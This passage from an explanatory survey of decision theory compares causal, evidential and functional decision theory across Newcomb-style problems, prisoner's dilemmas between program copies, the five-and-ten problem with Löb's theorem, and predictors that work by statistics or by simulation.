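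He also doubts that the defenders of FDT have a neutral definition of a fair problem. They say that in a fair problem the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. If "depend" means evidential dependence, Schwarz argues, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence that matters to causal theorists, they can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem is more exact, but the objection still applies. A causal theorist can understand which problems are decision-determined and still ask why doing well on them should matter more than doing well on action-determined problems.

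In a later post, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causal theorists choose from a five-star menu while evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. He concludes that comparisons of wealth matter only when everyone faces the same choice. Yudkowsky would also dismiss the dinner, because it is not decision-determined. He and Schwarz would disagree about whether people with a full box and people with an empty one face the same choice.

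Defenders of updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies before any observation, have recently taken a different approach to fairness in online forums. They treat a decision problem as a test that can be run on any decision rule, and ask whether an agent using that rule would have correct beliefs. A test is calibrated for a rule if the probabilities in the problem's description match what happens to agents who use that rule.

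The gum problem fails this condition for many rules. According to its statistics, chewers are much more likely than abstainers to carry the gene. But if everyone in the test follows CDT, everyone chews, and carriers are as common among chewers as in the whole population. If everyone follows a rule that says to abstain, the same is true of abstainers. On this view, it is unfair to blame either rule for its advice, because the statistics do not hold for the people who follow it. Lewis would have resisted the condition, because he wanted decision theory to advise people who do not fully know how they make decisions. Such people might reasonably apply the population's statistics to themselves.

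Newcomb's problem is calibrated for every rule that leads to a definite choice, because the predictor is equally accurate whatever theory people follow. A causal theorist can accept this and still deny that the test is fair, because a two-boxer who correctly believes the box is empty still has no chance of finding a million in it.

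## Two copies of one program, and a program that reasons about itself

One way to predict what a computer program will do is to run another copy of it. If both copies start from the same input and neither malfunctions, they give the same answer as a matter of logic. Neither answer causes the other, but the connection is much stronger than the one between a gene and a habit. Philosophers disagree about whether such a connection should count in a decision, and it has proved surprisingly hard to say what the connection is.

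### The prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's prizes

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each decide whether to help themselves at the other's expense. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, chose prizes that make the comparison with Newcomb's problem exact. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. If a prisoner declines it, she gets no reward for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. One prisoner's winnings are these:

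| | Other prisoner declines | Other prisoner takes |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we relabel the columns "million in the box" and "box empty", this becomes the matrix of Newcomb's problem. In both problems the agent can take $1,000, and her choice does not affect whether she also receives $1 million. The million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on another person's choice here.

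Lewis thought this difference inessential. Newcomb's problem needs only a process whose result could justify a prediction, whether or not anyone makes one. Watching a replica of the agent face the same choice is such a process. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It might also be another person in the same position, even a poor replica, because EDT and CDT disagree once her choice matches the agent's slightly more often than chance. Lewis therefore rejected the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to teach us anything. Prisoner's dilemmas are common, and he regarded them as the most down-to-earth versions of the problem.

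He concluded that people who take one box, and people who decline the $1,000 because their partner thinks as they do, hold "one opinion in two guises". He disagreed with them in both cases, and would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the partners were or how certain he was that they would decide alike.

Now suppose that both prisoners are copies of one deterministic program, meaning that its code and input determine its output, and that both receive the same input. They must make the same choice, so two of the four cells in the matrix cannot occur. Each gets $1,000,000 if both decline and $1,000 if both take.

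If she does not yet know what she will do, these two sums are her evidential mapping. The causal mapping still uses all four cells, and under it taking is better by $1,000, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. If the rules pair every player with a copy of herself, there is also a decision-type mapping, and it agrees with the evidential one. If the rules instead paired every player with the same program, another player who declined might get nothing, and the problem would not be decision-determined.

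### Whether she controls the copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the case of exact copies the most convincing argument against CDT. In his version, the copies are so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have chosen. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes, the other writes too. If someone offered one of them ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she would fail, even if she chose her words on a whim. Carlsmith infers that in every practical sense she controls what her copy writes, and that she likewise controls whether her copy takes the $1,000.

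He thinks the usual excuse for two-boxing is weaker here, since no eccentric predictor is rewarding irrational choices. The argument also doesn't depend on what she would have promised in advance, so she can use it after the copying as well as before.

Carlsmith also objects to the figures a causal theorist uses. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that her copy will take the thousand. CDT then values declining at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. But if she declines, she will certainly get a million. He considers it a mistake to choose by numbers she knows to be wrong.

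A causal theorist can reply that the figures are comparisons of two acts with the copy's choice held fixed, not forecasts. Whatever the copy does, taking yields $1,000 more. In the whiteboard case, both copies inherited their code from one original. A causal theorist can treat this as a common cause, like the gene, and say that what Carlsmith calls control is only a perfect correlation.

This reply faces an objection here that it does not face in the gene case. A carrier of the gene can either chew gum or abstain, but when both copies run the same program, one cannot decline while the other takes. The causal theorist's advice therefore depends on cells of the decision table that the description of the problem rules out. She may answer that all agents who deliberate consider acts they will not perform, and that for a deterministic program those acts are impossible too.

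Under CDT, the agent should take the box even though she can't tell which copy she is. Whichever copy she is, taking the box adds $1,000 to her own winnings, and she does not care about the other copy's.

CDT's advice also depends on the timing of the copying, as it does on the timing of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a program that can rewrite itself before or after someone copies it. CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to decline if it hasn't been copied yet, but not if it has, even though the copies are still identical and if one rewrote itself, the other would too.

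### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out to describe the link between the copies without calling it causal. They start with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other does too. The calculators may well have a common cause, since many of the same historical events probably led to both. But the displays would still match if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently and each built one of the calculators.

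Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down what her calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. Correlation alone does not qualify. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

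FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. The comparison is easiest to see in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. His operation "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone. If V is the agent's utility, CDT selects the act a with the highest value of

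E(V | do(Act = a))

where "Act" stands for what her body does. FDT selects the a with the highest value of

E(V | do(F = a))

where F stands for the output of her decision function on her present input. For the twins, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The agent draws a graph with arrows from F to her own act and to her copy's act, and from both acts to her winnings.
2. She sets F to "decline". Both acts become "decline", and she wins $1,000,000.
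3. She sets F to "take". Both acts become "take", and she wins $1,000.
4. The first sum is larger, so she declines.

A causal theorist would set the agent's own act to each value in turn. No arrow leads from that act to the copy's act, so the copy's act would not change.

An agent who follows this reasoning can be nearly certain that her copy will decline. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, this does not tempt her to take the extra $1,000, because she evaluates taking it by changing F again, which also changes the copy's act. They discuss the same possible temptation in connection with one-boxing. She thinks the copy will decline only because she thinks the function they share has that output.

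EDT also recommends declining, so the twins do not distinguish it from FDT, but the charity's trust does. The gene plays no part in computing the woman's decision function, so no arrow leads from F to the gene, and FDT recommends that she accept the $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends that she take one box, because a good predictor in effect has a working model of her decision function. The two problems have the same evidential mapping and the same causal mapping, so FDT violates the mapping thesis on both readings. It satisfies the thesis for a further mapping, which assigns to each output of the agent's decision function the lottery that results when everything that depends on that function changes with it. FDT also gives a one-boxer who accepts the charity's money the explanation that Nozick asked for.

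### The act the program does not perform

This mapping needs an entry for every option, but a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. If the code makes the agent decline, "F = take" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". There is no possible world where it is true, so we can't use one to determine what would have happened if the agent had taken.

One of Carlsmith's readers gave an example in which both copies took the $1,000. Suppose we say to one of them, "If you had declined, your copy would have declined too, and you would have a million." This seems to follow because the copies are identical. But "If you had declined, your copy would still have taken the thousand, and you would have nothing" seems to follow too. The program takes the $1,000 on this input, so the supposition that it declined contradicts a logical truth, and in standard logic everything follows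 from a contradiction.

EDT also has a problem when an agent has worked out her own output. She gives the other act a credence of zero, so her credence in any outcome given that act is undefined. Allowing for accidents would give every act a small probability, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that this brings in irrelevant evidence. For example, an agent that would perform some act only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits will treat the act as evidence that it was struck.

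In the twins case, EDT's recommendation can depend on whether the agent knows her own code's output. Suppose each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing the opposite of what it is coded to do. If the agent knows that the code's output is "take", then her declining would be an accident, and her copy would almost certainly still take. On the evidential mapping, declining is then worth $1 and taking is worth $1,001. If she knows that the output is "decline", then declining is worth $999,999 and taking is worth $1,000,999. Either way, EDT recommends taking the thousand. It recommends declining only while she is uncertain about the code's output, which is a logical fact.

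This problem affects CDT less, because CDT evaluates an act only by what the act would cause, without considering the code that produces it. FDT has to consider the code, because the code connects the agent to her copy.

### Five dollars or ten

A program might avoid these difficulties by reasoning with proofs. It would look for proofs of the form "if I perform this act, I get this sum", and then perform the act with the highest proven sum. The five-and-ten problem shows that this method can fail even when the program only has to choose between five dollars and ten.

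A program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it prefers more money. It has its own code and a full description of the situation. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which are strong enough to describe what computer programs do. It tries to prove a sentence of the form "If the program takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y." If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

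This can fail even though the $10 bill is worth more, because "if" in these sentences is the conditional of formal logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the sentence "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. The search will then find a proof in which x is greater than y, so the program takes the $5.
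3. The program gets $5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The program does not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well, since its "if" part is false.
5. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true.

So far we have shown only that S is true if it has a proof, which we would expect of any sentence. We still need to show that S has a proof, and for that we use Löb's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates to 1953. According to the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. This is surprising because it means that arithmetic can prove that its own proofs of a sentence are reliable only when it can already prove the sentence.

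All five steps use only the program's code and the rules of the situation, so we can carry them out within Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of S. If the program searches long enough, it finds one and takes the $5.

Everything in the proof is true, since the program does get $5 and does not take the $10. The mistake is to treat "if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" as information about what the $10 bill would have been worth. That sentence is true only because the program acts on it, and people who work on the problem call such a sentence a spurious counterfactual.

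Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers programs that can read each other's code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than both defecting for lack of a proof. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would bring a higher payoff at no risk.

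### Repairs

The oldest repair, called the chicken rule, is to make the program take any action it proves it will not take. The discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes the rule for the five-and-ten problem, where the program takes the $10 if it proves that it takes the $5. The rule is named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

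The setup of the problem gives a proof that if the program takes the $10, it gets $10. Together with a proof of S, this would prove that the program does not take the $10. Under the chicken rule, the program would then take the $10, so arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, there is therefore no proof of S. The earlier argument fails at its second step, because a proof of S no longer guarantees that the program takes the $5.

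Another repair changes the order of the search. In an algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the program goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some option leads to each one, and stops when it finds a proof. In the five-and-ten problem it begins with the outcome of $10. It cannot find a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10, because if it did, it would take the $5 and get only $5. It does find a proof that taking the $10 leads to $10, so it takes the $10 without checking which options lead to $0. A program that uses this search on itself reliably selects the option with the best provable outcome.

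The guarantee disappears when we use the search to judge another program. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three options, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. Consider a program whose entire code is "output Low". We can prove in arithmetic that this program does not output Med, so we can also prove that if it outputs Med, it gets 3. A search that tries Med first will report Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it means to ask how well this program would have done by "choosing" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent at all.

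*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* criticises the whole approach of inferring an option's value from the supposition that the agent chose it. A good agent chooses an option only when it is the right one, so on that supposition almost anything may look right. The obvious alternative is to leave the agent's reasoning out of the supposition by deleting the program from the description of the situation and writing "10" where its output should go. The result is then $10, and a spurious proof cannot arise.

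But this is the causal theorist's method in another form, and it isn't enough for the twins, whose situation contains the program twice. If we replace only the agent's own copy with "decline", the other copy runs as before, and we get the causal mapping. If we replace both copies, we get FDT's mapping. So we have to know beforehand which parts of the world are running the program, and the proof search was supposed to establish this.

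### When a proof-based agent does as well as possible

Fallenstein proved that the best-first search succeeds on a large class of problems. The proof uses provability logic, which treats "there is a proof that" as a logical operator. A decision problem here is a description of a world with a gap for an agent. The world may run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the world, because two programs that each ran the other would never finish.

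In the theorem, a problem is fair if one can prove in arithmetic that any two agents who perform the same act get the same outcome. A fair problem is a strict version of a decision-determined problem, one without chance. According to the theorem, for every fair problem there is a true axiom that, when added to Peano arithmetic, enables the agent to get the best outcome any agent could get.

In a fair problem, each act has a definite outcome, even if no one can work it out. For the proof, let the extra axiom be a list of the acts with their outcomes. The agent can then prove that the best act leads to the best outcome on the list. It cannot prove that any act leads to a better one. If it did, it would perform that act and, because its axioms are true, get an outcome better than the best on the list, which is impossible. So it chooses the best act.

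This may seem to give the agent the answer in advance, just as Yudkowsky gave Gloria her list of lotteries. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains a stronger theorem. On a fair problem, the agent does at least as well as any given rival theory if the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival would choose and what it would get. These axioms need not mention the problem, because a strong enough statement that arithmetic is consistent will do.

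The twins satisfy the condition, because their world runs the program twice and pays according to the outputs. Any two agents who decline in it get $1,000,000. A proof-based agent first searches for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000 and finds none. It then proves that declining leads to $1,000,000, so it declines. The proof search finds the second copy without anyone having to draw an arrow from F to it. It would do so even if the copy were written in a different programming language, as long as arithmetic could prove that the two always agree.

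The theorem is limited because the extra axiom has to suit the problem, and no single agent of this kind is optimal on every fair problem. For any version of the agent, we can build a problem that computes what that version would do, then gives the second prize for that act and the top prize for any other. The problem is fair because the prize depends only on the act, but the targeted version always gets the second prize, while some very simple program gets the top one. A version with stronger axioms can win the top prize on this problem, but a similar problem can be built against it.

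The other main limit concerns worlds that predict the agent's answer by proof. Suppose one world gives a prize if arithmetic proves that the agent says yes, and another gives a prize if arithmetic proves that the agent says no. A program that always says yes wins in the first world, and one that always says no wins in the second, but no proof-based agent wins in both. Such an agent's answers depend only on which of its proof searches succeed. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every search would succeed and the agent would give the same answer in both worlds. Proving that the agent says yes in one world and no in the other would therefore prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's 1931 theorem, arithmetic cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

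Stronger axioms do not remove this weakness. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers an agent that uses a stronger proof system at each stage of its search. It finds that a program with a constant output can still do better than this agent in a world where the agent's action is predicted by proof.

Fallenstein also found a form of the five-and-ten problem on which the best-first search fails. The $5 bill still pays $5. The $10 bill pays $10, unless there is a proof in arithmetic that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays nothing. Since arithmetic proves only truths, an agent that takes the $10 bill will get $10. But the agent takes the $5 bill. Let T be the sentence "If the agent takes the $10 bill, there is a proof that it does not."

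1. Suppose there is a proof of T. There is then also a proof that taking the $10 bill pays nothing.
2. The agent takes the $10 bill only if it finds a proof that doing so pays something.
3. The two proofs together would prove that the agent does not take it.
4. So if there is a proof of T, then T is true, and by Löb's theorem there is a proof of T.

The agent therefore concludes that taking the $10 bill would pay nothing, and the proof it relies on is valid. The theorem does not cover this problem, because the payments depend on what is provable about the agent as well as on what it does. Payments also depend on what is provable in many worlds where a predictor reasons about an agent instead of running it, so the theorem covers the twins much better than Newcomb's problem.

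An agent that predicts perfectly may still do badly against one that cannot. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives her own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human player has heard that her opponent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The opponent, a proof-based agent, foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. The human gets $9 because she committed to 9 without being able to simulate the agent.

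### The missing theory

Proof search is one attempt to say what would follow if a program had a different output. FDT needs such an account, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they do not have one. Their formula requires the agent to start with a correct graph of logical dependence, but they write that it is not yet clear how to construct the graph, or even whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it. They call the lack of an account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and consider inferring these dependencies from observation perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

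An agent who asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output is supposing a contradiction. She could avoid this by asking what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the function she actually has. For the forecast to match the act, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the substitute, which raises the same difficulty.

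Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also tell when others are predicting them, and can think sensibly about how the prediction would have differed if they had changed their minds.

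The comparison with mathematicians is only partly convincing. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false wants to know everything that follows, and if she reaches a contradiction, she has learned that the conjecture is true. An agent who supposes that her function has a different output wants her copy's act to change and the rest of arithmetic to stay the same, so she needs a rule for where the changes stop. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic the supposition violates and how the violation affects other programs, and they are not sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

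The gap matters most when the partner is similar to the agent but not an exact copy. Two people might agree about all the physical facts and probabilities but disagree about whether the partner's choice subjunctively depends on the agent's function. They would then assign different FDT mappings to the same problem, and FDT does not yet provide a way to determine which mapping is correct.

CDT is also incomplete here, though less so. It treats the agent's act as a single item that we can change while leaving its causes alone. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a real program's act arises from many transistors, and that some acts may need so much computation that the machine overheats. A model that represents the act as one item omits that hardware. A causal theorist therefore also has to decide what changes along with the act. But she can start from Pearl's account of how to discover causes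 by observation and experiment, while no comparable account exists for logical dependence.

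## Equally accurate predictions made by different methods

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice without running her program. Three predictors, for example, might offer Newcomb's boxes with the usual prizes. The first, a statistician, knows only which group each player belongs to. The second, a judge of character, talks to each player for an hour and forms an impression of her. The third, a simulator, scans each player's brain and runs her reasoning on a computer. Each correctly predicts the choices of 90 per cent of the people who take one box and 90 per cent of the people who take both.

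A player who knows the accuracy but not the method cannot tell these games apart, so no theory can recommend different choices to her in them. If she knows the method and still thinks the 90 per cent accuracy applies to her, all three games have the evidential mapping of Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends taking one box in each. They also share its causal mapping, provided she is sure she is choosing after the forecast, so CDT recommends taking both boxes in each. FDT can treat the games differently because it takes into account whether the forecast depends on the function she computes when she decides.

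| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | One box, if the 90 per cent applies to her | Both | Both |
| Judge of character | One box, if the 90 per cent applies to her | Both | Depends on whether the impression models her reasoning |
| Simulator | One box | Both, unless she may be the simulation | One box |

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) suggests a statistician who predicts players' choices from their nationality alone. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose equal numbers of each play, and 90 per cent of each group follow its tendency. The statistician puts a million in every Scot's box and nothing in any English player's. Nine in ten one-boxers are then Scots, who find the million, and nine in ten two-boxers are English, who do not find it.

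A Scot who knows all this can be certain that her box is full, so EDT tells her to take both. The 90 per cent applies to her only if she is ignorant of something. Suppose she knows that she is Scottish but thinks it equally likely that the Scots or the English are the one-boxers. If she sees herself as a typical Scot, taking one box is evidence that Scots favour it, and her credence that her box is full becomes

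0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

EDT then recommends taking one box. The game has no decision-type mapping, because a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, while an English player who does the same gets $1,000.

### A statistician who could exist

Ahmed once wrote that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem, and José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a realistic case in full. The statistician Radford Neal takes up the challenge in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He describes a predictor who sorts people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. People in different categories differ in nearly everything else they do, so they very probably differ in how often they take one box.

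The predictor has to learn how often people in each category do so. It can't just ask them, because people often answer hypothetical questions one way and act another. Neal's predictor therefore deceives a trial group. It tells them that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, bribes witnesses to vouch for its record, and watches what they do. If the results would not support predictions that accurate, it claims a lower accuracy to a new group, and repeats this until the claim matches what it can achieve. Later players can then correctly believe the claimed accuracy based on a genuine record.

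A predictor may need adjusting to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 80 per cent of people are in a category where 5 per cent take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55 per cent do. A predictor that always forecasts the more common choice in each category is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 14 per cent of people in the larger category, it is right about 77 per cent of both groups. That accuracy is more than enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

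Neal describes a similar laboratory experiment from 1992, in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their earlier choices and predicted their next one. Supposedly, 92 per cent of those who took one box had found the prize in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. Sixty-five per cent of the subjects took one box. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier choices would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using data from the same 40 people. The stakes were only about a dollar.

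The harder condition to meet is that nothing the player knows about herself should change the probability that the forecast is right, given her choice. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing. The oracle, Cassandra, asks a player only whether she is a philosophy student. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The student knows that philosophy students nearly always take both, so she can work out beforehand that the box is empty, and even EDT tells her to take both.

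Neal calculates what players should believe when they know more or less than this. With a predictor who is right 70 per cent of the time and two equally common categories, a player who knows her category, but not which choice it favours, should still give the forecast a 70 per cent chance of being right. If she knows that only a fifth of people share her category, the figure falls to about 63 per cent. If the categories are equally common but she also knows a fact about herself that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share, it falls to about 56 per cent. These cases break the problem's strict conditions, but EDT and CDT still conflict in them. Real people know far more about themselves than these models include, and Neal accepts that whether anyone could set up a valid case is partly an empirical question, but he needs only a case that we can imagine without adding anything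 fantastic.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal argues that players should take both boxes from a statistician. He starts with the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that the person should smoke, and changes it to block the tickle defence. In his version everybody wants to smoke, and the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Smoking is therefore evidence of the lesion even after people take their desires into account, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal compares this with discovering that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, which would not lead anyone to decide badly to avoid cancer.

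His next case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, uses a single forecast for everyone instead of one for each player. The predictor samples the population and estimates how many people take one box. If the estimate is more than half, it puts a million in every player's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. The players know that the share of one-boxers is either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and they think these equally likely. A player who sees herself as typical should reason as the uncertain Scot did. Her credence that the boxes are full is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so the evidential mapping is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

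Yet one-boxers cannot taunt the two-boxers in their own town for being poor. Either everyone's opaque box there contains the million or nobody's does, and in both cases two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers can repeat the taunt if we pool the results of many towns of equal size, half with 90 per cent one-boxers and half with 10 per cent. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, though two-boxers do better in every town. But these averages mostly compare people in different towns, and taking one box does not move anyone to a richer town.

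This case also separates EDT from the defenders of the decision-type mapping. The payoff depends on what other people did and on which boxes the player takes, but on nothing else about her. The problem is therefore action-determined, and Yudkowsky's Gloria would take both boxes, although she takes one in Newcomb's problem. FDT also recommends taking both, unless the people in the sample reason so much like the player that their choices depend on the function she computes.

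Neal then returns to individual forecasts and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor there is right 80 per cent of the time, but the player does not know how it makes its predictions. The predictor might have church membership lists, library records or everyone's bowling scores, so her choice and the forecast may share any of a great many causes. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly which causes connected them, she would see that she should take both boxes, as the smoker sees that he should smoke. Since this is true of every possible set of connections, she should also take both boxes when she does not know which set exists.

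Ahmed rejects this last step. In a similar example by the philosopher John Pollock, the forecast comes from a gene, and a player can pay $500 to find out which variant she has. Ahmed replies that she faces a different problem after the test, because her choice is then no longer a sign of what is in the box. She may therefore take one box without the test and both boxes after it, whatever the result. Neal thinks EDT implies that a smoker should pay for such a test, and he finds it clearly irrational to pay for information when you know you will do the same thing whatever you learn.

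With the usual figures, EDT recommends paying the $500 only to a player who is more than 99.9 per cent certain that she would otherwise take one box. If buying the test is no evidence about the gene, a player who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both would expect $500,500 from buying the test and then taking both boxes, against $900,000 from taking one box untested. She would decline even a free test and would pay up to $399,000 to avoid seeing the result. Her willingness to pay is at least as odd as what Neal objects to, and it resembles the fee that Wells's evidential theorist pays to avoid looking at the light. An evidential theorist can still accept both results, since Neal's step from known to unknown causes assumes that only influence matters. His cases are most persuasive against someone who takes one box when the predictor is a statistician but smokes in his version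 of the smoking lesion problem.

### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about the simulator. He thinks that no set of categories could give nearly perfect forecasts, because a stray memory or a broken pencil lead may change a player's mind. Such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts and surroundings. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If so, the simulation would be conscious, and it could not tell from its experience that it was not the real player.

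The player should therefore give some credence, say 0.5, to being the simulation. Neal assumes that she cares about the real person's money whichever she is. Suppose that the simulation always chooses as the real person does, but an assistant fills the box wrongly one time in ten, so the accuracy is still 90 per cent. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box raises the probability that the box contains the million from 0.1 to 0.9, an expected gain of $800,000 for the real person.

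| | Credence | Effect of taking one box instead of both | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is the real person | 0.5 | −$1,000 | −$500 |
| She is the simulation | 0.5 | +$800,000 | +$400,000 |

On the causal mapping, taking one box is better by $399,500. Neal's figure is $499,500, because in his version any errors come from the simulation itself. The simulated choice then fully determines what goes into the box, so the gain is the same at every level of accuracy. CDT recommends taking one box even when the player's credence that she is the simulation is far below one half. With the careless assistant, any credence above about 0.125 per cent is enough, the same threshold as for a player who suspects that an observer will fill the box after watching her.

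The resemblance arises because a simulated player's choice comes before the money is placed and determines where it goes. With the careless assistant, the evidential mapping is still that of Newcomb's problem, with expected payoffs of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. The causal mapping has changed, because the player now thinks her choice may influence the contents of the box. CDT therefore recommends a different choice without violating the mapping thesis on the causal reading. On the evidential reading, the thesis implies that her doubt about whether she is simulated makes no difference to what she should choose.

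Neal acknowledges that this might not count as Newcomb's problem, since the player is no longer sure that the box is already full or empty. The argument also depends on a simulated player caring how much money the real person gets. If she didn't care, her choice would matter to her only if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has the real person's memories and is never sure that she isn't that person.

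A small change to the story removes the player's doubt about whether she is simulated, without making the prediction less accurate. Suppose the simulated room has green walls and the real one has white walls, the player knows this, and the colour does not affect anyone's choice. A player who sees white walls knows that she is real, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes, while EDT and FDT still recommend taking one. The simulation argument therefore gives causal theorists a reason to take one box from some simulators, but they still disagree with people who would take one box from any accurate simulator.

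Neal adds that a player may do best to randomise if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations to improve its forecast. In a simplified case, the predictor runs 101 simulations and fills the opaque box if most of them take only that box. Each simulation makes its own random choice, independently of the others and of the real player. If the player plans to take both boxes with probability 1/4, she gains $250 on average from the transparent box. The chance that most of the simulations take both is so small that it costs her less than a dollar on average. Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises would remove this advantage.

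### Where FDT changes its advice

Unlike the statistician, the simulator runs the player's decision function. MacAskill argues that most possible predictors are more like the statistician. They might base their predictions on a player's past choices, or paint the transparent box in her favourite colour and expect her to find it hard to leave behind. On the most natural interpretation of FDT, the link between such a prediction and the player's choice is a mere correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes.

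Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation. This reply works against anyone drawn to FDT by the predictor's record alone, but it is less effective against Yudkowsky, who wanted a theory that recommends both one-boxing and chewing the gum, and so needed to discount some correlations.

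MacAskill's next objection concerns the line between predictors and other physical processes. He imagines a process S that, like the smoking lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. If no predictor is involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S puts the money there through another agent, who inspects S, sees that it will make the player take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing in this case, and asks why the agent's involvement should matter so much. The agent's understanding of what it is doing could range from almost none to complete, and FDT's advice would have to change somewhere in that range. He adds a second series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated, until it works like a predictor. At some point in this series, a tiny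 physical change in S would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

FDT's defenders can reject the step with the intermediary. Someone who reads S and fills the box based on it has not computed the player's decision function, just as a doctor who reads a gene test has not, so FDT can still recommend taking both boxes. The series of cases in which S becomes more complicated is harder to dismiss, because it starts with a lesion and ends with a simulation.

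One reply is that every theory that ranks options has such switching points. CDT's recommendation changes when a player's credence that she faces an observer passes 0.125 per cent, and nobody counts this against CDT. But the causal values of the two options are equal at that point, so the switch makes very little difference. The same is true of FDT only if the dependence between function and forecast comes in degrees. If the dependence is either wholly present or absent, a slight change in S can make the value of taking one box jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

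### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

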